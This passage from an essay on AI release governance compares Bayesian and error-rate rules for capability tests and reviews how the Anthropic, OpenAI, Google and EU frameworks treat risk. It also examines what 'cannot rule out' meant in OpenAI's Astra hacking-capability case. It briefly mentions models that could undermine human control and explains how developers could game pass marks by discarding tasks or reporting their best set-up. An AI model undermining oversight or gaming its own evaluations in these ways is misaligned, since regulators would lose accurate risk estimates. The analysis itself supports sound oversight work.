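The formula also assumes the minister must choose now. With L at 100, the minister could order 40 more tasks and release the model if it solved 14 or fewer of them, because the posterior would then be below 1%. Under the flat prior, the chance of that result is a little over 40%. The extra tasks are probably worth running if they take a week and the delay would last months.

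### Error rates as policy

Neyman's alternative is to set the rule before anyone sees a result. The regulator decides who bears the burden of proof, how often the test may clear a model exactly at the threshold, and how often it should clear one well below it. These choices determine the number of tasks and the pass mark. With the usual 5% error rate and the burden on the developer, the model that solved 15 of 40 fails, although it would pass the cost-based rule with L at 10.

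For a 40-task test and a flat prior, each value of L implies a pass mark, and each pass mark has error rates.

| L | Highest posterior that allows release | Most tasks the model may solve | Models exactly at 50% that pass | Models with a true rate of 30% that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 15 | 7.7% | 88% |
| 19 | 5% | 14 | 4.0% | 81% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 12 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% | 31% |

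A minister who sets L at 10 therefore accepts an error rate of 7.7% at the threshold, even if nobody mentions it. A regulator who sets the pass mark at 12 makes the same decisions as someone with a flat prior and an L between about 70 and 170. This match depends on the prior. The expert who expected success rates near 20% would release the model that solved 15 tasks even with L at 100, and the one who expected 60% would delay it even with L at 10.

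The two approaches are difficult for institutions in different ways. To use the cost-based rule, officials need a prior that others will accept, and somebody has to say publicly how many needless delays would be as bad as one unsafe release. A minister who answers "ten" has agreed to tolerate a 9% chance that a released model is unsafe, which would be uncomfortable to defend after an accident. An error rate is easier to present as a technical standard, although choosing 5% rather than 1% also means weighing delays against unsafe releases. The regulator must also stick to that error rate when a result looks reassuring but narrowly fails.

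Developers are poorly placed to set L or the error rates because they bear much of the cost of a delay but only part of the harm from an unsafe release. If a developer bore the whole cost of a delay and a tenth of the harm, an L of 100 for society would be an L of 10 for the developer, and its preferred cut-off would be 9% rather than 1%. Developers mostly set their own standards at present, but a legislature or regulator that answers for both the delay and the harm should set L or the error rates.

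### What current rules ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has numerical thresholds. One way to cross its threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed. But Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling and find it "plausible" that automation is largely responsible, and the policy gives no probability for either. Its recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, which is close to the comparison behind the cost-based rule, but the policy doesn't require numbers.

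Anthropic's earlier approach was closer to Neyman's. The first version of the policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Relying on judgement has also been difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

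OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall" but gives no target for either. Recall is the share of dangerous models (those over a threshold) that the test flags, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous. Like a posterior, it depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose the 40-task test flags any model that solves 15 or more tasks, and that the true solve rate is 50% for dangerous models and 30% for safe ones. Recall is then 96%. Precision is 83% if half the models are dangerous, but only 36% if one in ten is.

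The company does set "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand. An internal advisory group then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. These details come from the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

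Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines several of its critical capability levels by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, like the p × L in the cost-based rule, but Google gives no figure for it. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

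Only the EU's code of practice explicitly requires an estimate of probability. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must estimate the "probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. They may give ranges of percentages and of damage in euros, or use words such as "unlikely" and "high". Developers write their own criteria for accepting a risk and must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a record of retests that overturned earlier results would help developers set it.

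| Document | Standard for going ahead | Is a probability required? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | An explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks | No | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, if the model has reached a High level | No | Company leadership, advised by an internal group |
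| Google's framework | The remaining risk is at an "acceptable level" | No | An internal "governance function" |
| EU code | The risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | Yes, but words are enough | The developer, which must justify the decision to the EU's AI Office |

None of these standards sets a p-value, a confidence level or a cut-off probability. An evaluator could comply with any of them using Bayesian statistics, frequentist statistics or no formal statistics.

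### What "cannot rule out" means

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

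The August announcement gave no probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and no statistical framework assigns the phrase a number. In the table, the phrase describes the model that solved 15 of 40 tasks.

| Form of report | "We cannot rule out that the model is over 50%" means | Result for 15 successes in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| P-value | The p-value against "over 50%" is above a chosen cut-off | 0.077, so ruled out at 0.10 but not at 0.05 |
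| Confidence interval | The interval at a chosen level includes 50% or more | The 80% interval ends at 48%, the 95% interval at 53% |
| Posterior probability | The probability of "over 50%" is above a chosen cut-off | 5.9%, so ruled out at 10% but not at 5% |
| Bayes factor | The data favour "below 50%" by less than a chosen factor | About 16, so ruled out at 10 but not at 100 |

If the phrase is taken literally, no one could ever clear a model. Even if the model failed all 40 tasks, there would still be about a one in two trillion chance, under the flat prior, that its true success rate is over 50%. Whoever uses the phrase must have some lower standard of proof in mind, but readers can't tell what it is.

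The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the company. Under Google's definition, a model reaches the level for "stealth and situational awareness" when its abilities are such that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. With such a definition, as with a null hypothesis of "unsafe", a company with weak evidence has to treat the model as having reached the level.

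A low standard of proof may be reasonable when the precaution imposes little burden. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company specifies adequate safeguards, but in August OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing. If a precaution is a tenth as burdensome as a full delay and prevents the harm equally well, an L of 10 becomes 100, and the precaution is worth taking at a probability of 1% instead of 9%. Readers can't tell from one phrase which of several precautions the evidence justifies.

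Evaluators could make the phrase much more useful by stating beforehand which results would rule a capability out, but they often haven't. As *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* pointed out in 2025, OpenAI cited insufficient success on professional-level hacking challenges as a reason to consider its models safe, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too high. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

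### Objections to publishing one probability

A figure like 5.9% looks more precise than the evidence justifies. Allowing for a possibly faulty test raised it to between 7% and 34%. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its fixed buffer applies here too, since reporting a number that nobody can support may be worse than reporting none.

Evaluators can answer part of this by rounding and by publishing the range. The remaining imprecision matters for some decisions and not for others. With L at 100, every figure from 7% to 34% leads to a delay. With L at 10, the 9% cut-off lies inside the range, so the minister can see that the evidence doesn't settle whether to delay. Writing "low" instead would make that uncertainty harder to see without reducing it.

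The reply works less well when L is very large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test is worthless, and that if it is, the model is as likely as not to be over the threshold. The total probability that the model is over the threshold then can't fall below 0.5%, however many tasks it fails. If L is above 199, the cut-off is lower than 0.5%, so no score on the test could justify a release. For the worst harms, the minister needs to distinguish between very small probabilities. A capability test can't do that, so the case for release would have to rest on safeguards or on different evidence about the model.

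A published cut-off also gives developers a target, which they could reach by choosing which results to report as well as by choosing a favourable prior. Suppose L is 10 and a model solves 16 of 40 tasks, for a posterior of 10.6%. If the developer finds a reason to discard a solved task as faulty, the score becomes 15 of 39 and the posterior falls to 7.7%, which passes. A developer could also test five slightly different set-ups and publish only the lowest score. If the five results were independent, a model exactly at the threshold would pass about 33% of the time, compared with 7.7% with a single set-up.

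P-values can be manipulated in the same ways. Discarding two solved tasks from the original 15 of 40 lowers the p-value from 0.077 to 0.036. Verbal ratings are even easier to adjust, because a company can move from "low" to "very low" without changing the data. The usual defence is to fix the tasks, the grounds for excluding them and the pass mark before the test, and to have someone other than the developer run it. Pfizer and BioNTech fixed the rule for their vaccine trial in advance in this way. Anthropic's experience suggests that such rules would need frequent revision, so a regulator would also have to control when developers may change them. Graded precautions would also help. If a developer had to add monitoring at 1%, restrict access at 5% and delay release at 9%, it would gain less by lowering its result from 10.6% to 7.7% than it would under a single cut-off.

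The last objection is that reporting a posterior can shift responsibility for the release decision to the evaluator. If everyone knows that the limit is 9%, an evaluator who reports 8% has in effect released the model, and a minister can blame the evaluator if it causes harm. An evaluator who thinks the limit is too lax may be tempted to report 10% to block the release. Forensic scientists avoid some of this problem by leaving the prior to the court, but an evaluator who publishes a posterior has already chosen a prior.

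Current practice blurs responsibility more, though. When a company calls a risk "acceptable", it combines an estimate of how likely the harm is with a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, and outsiders can't dispute one without the other. The same people may also make both judgements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. One way to satisfy the EU code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products.

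If the probability and L are both published, different people can make the two judgements. Evaluators would be responsible for the 5.9% and the prior behind it, and the minister for choosing an L of 10 rather than 100. The minister would have to announce L before seeing the result, because anyone who knows the posterior is 5.9% knows that any L below 16 will permit the release.
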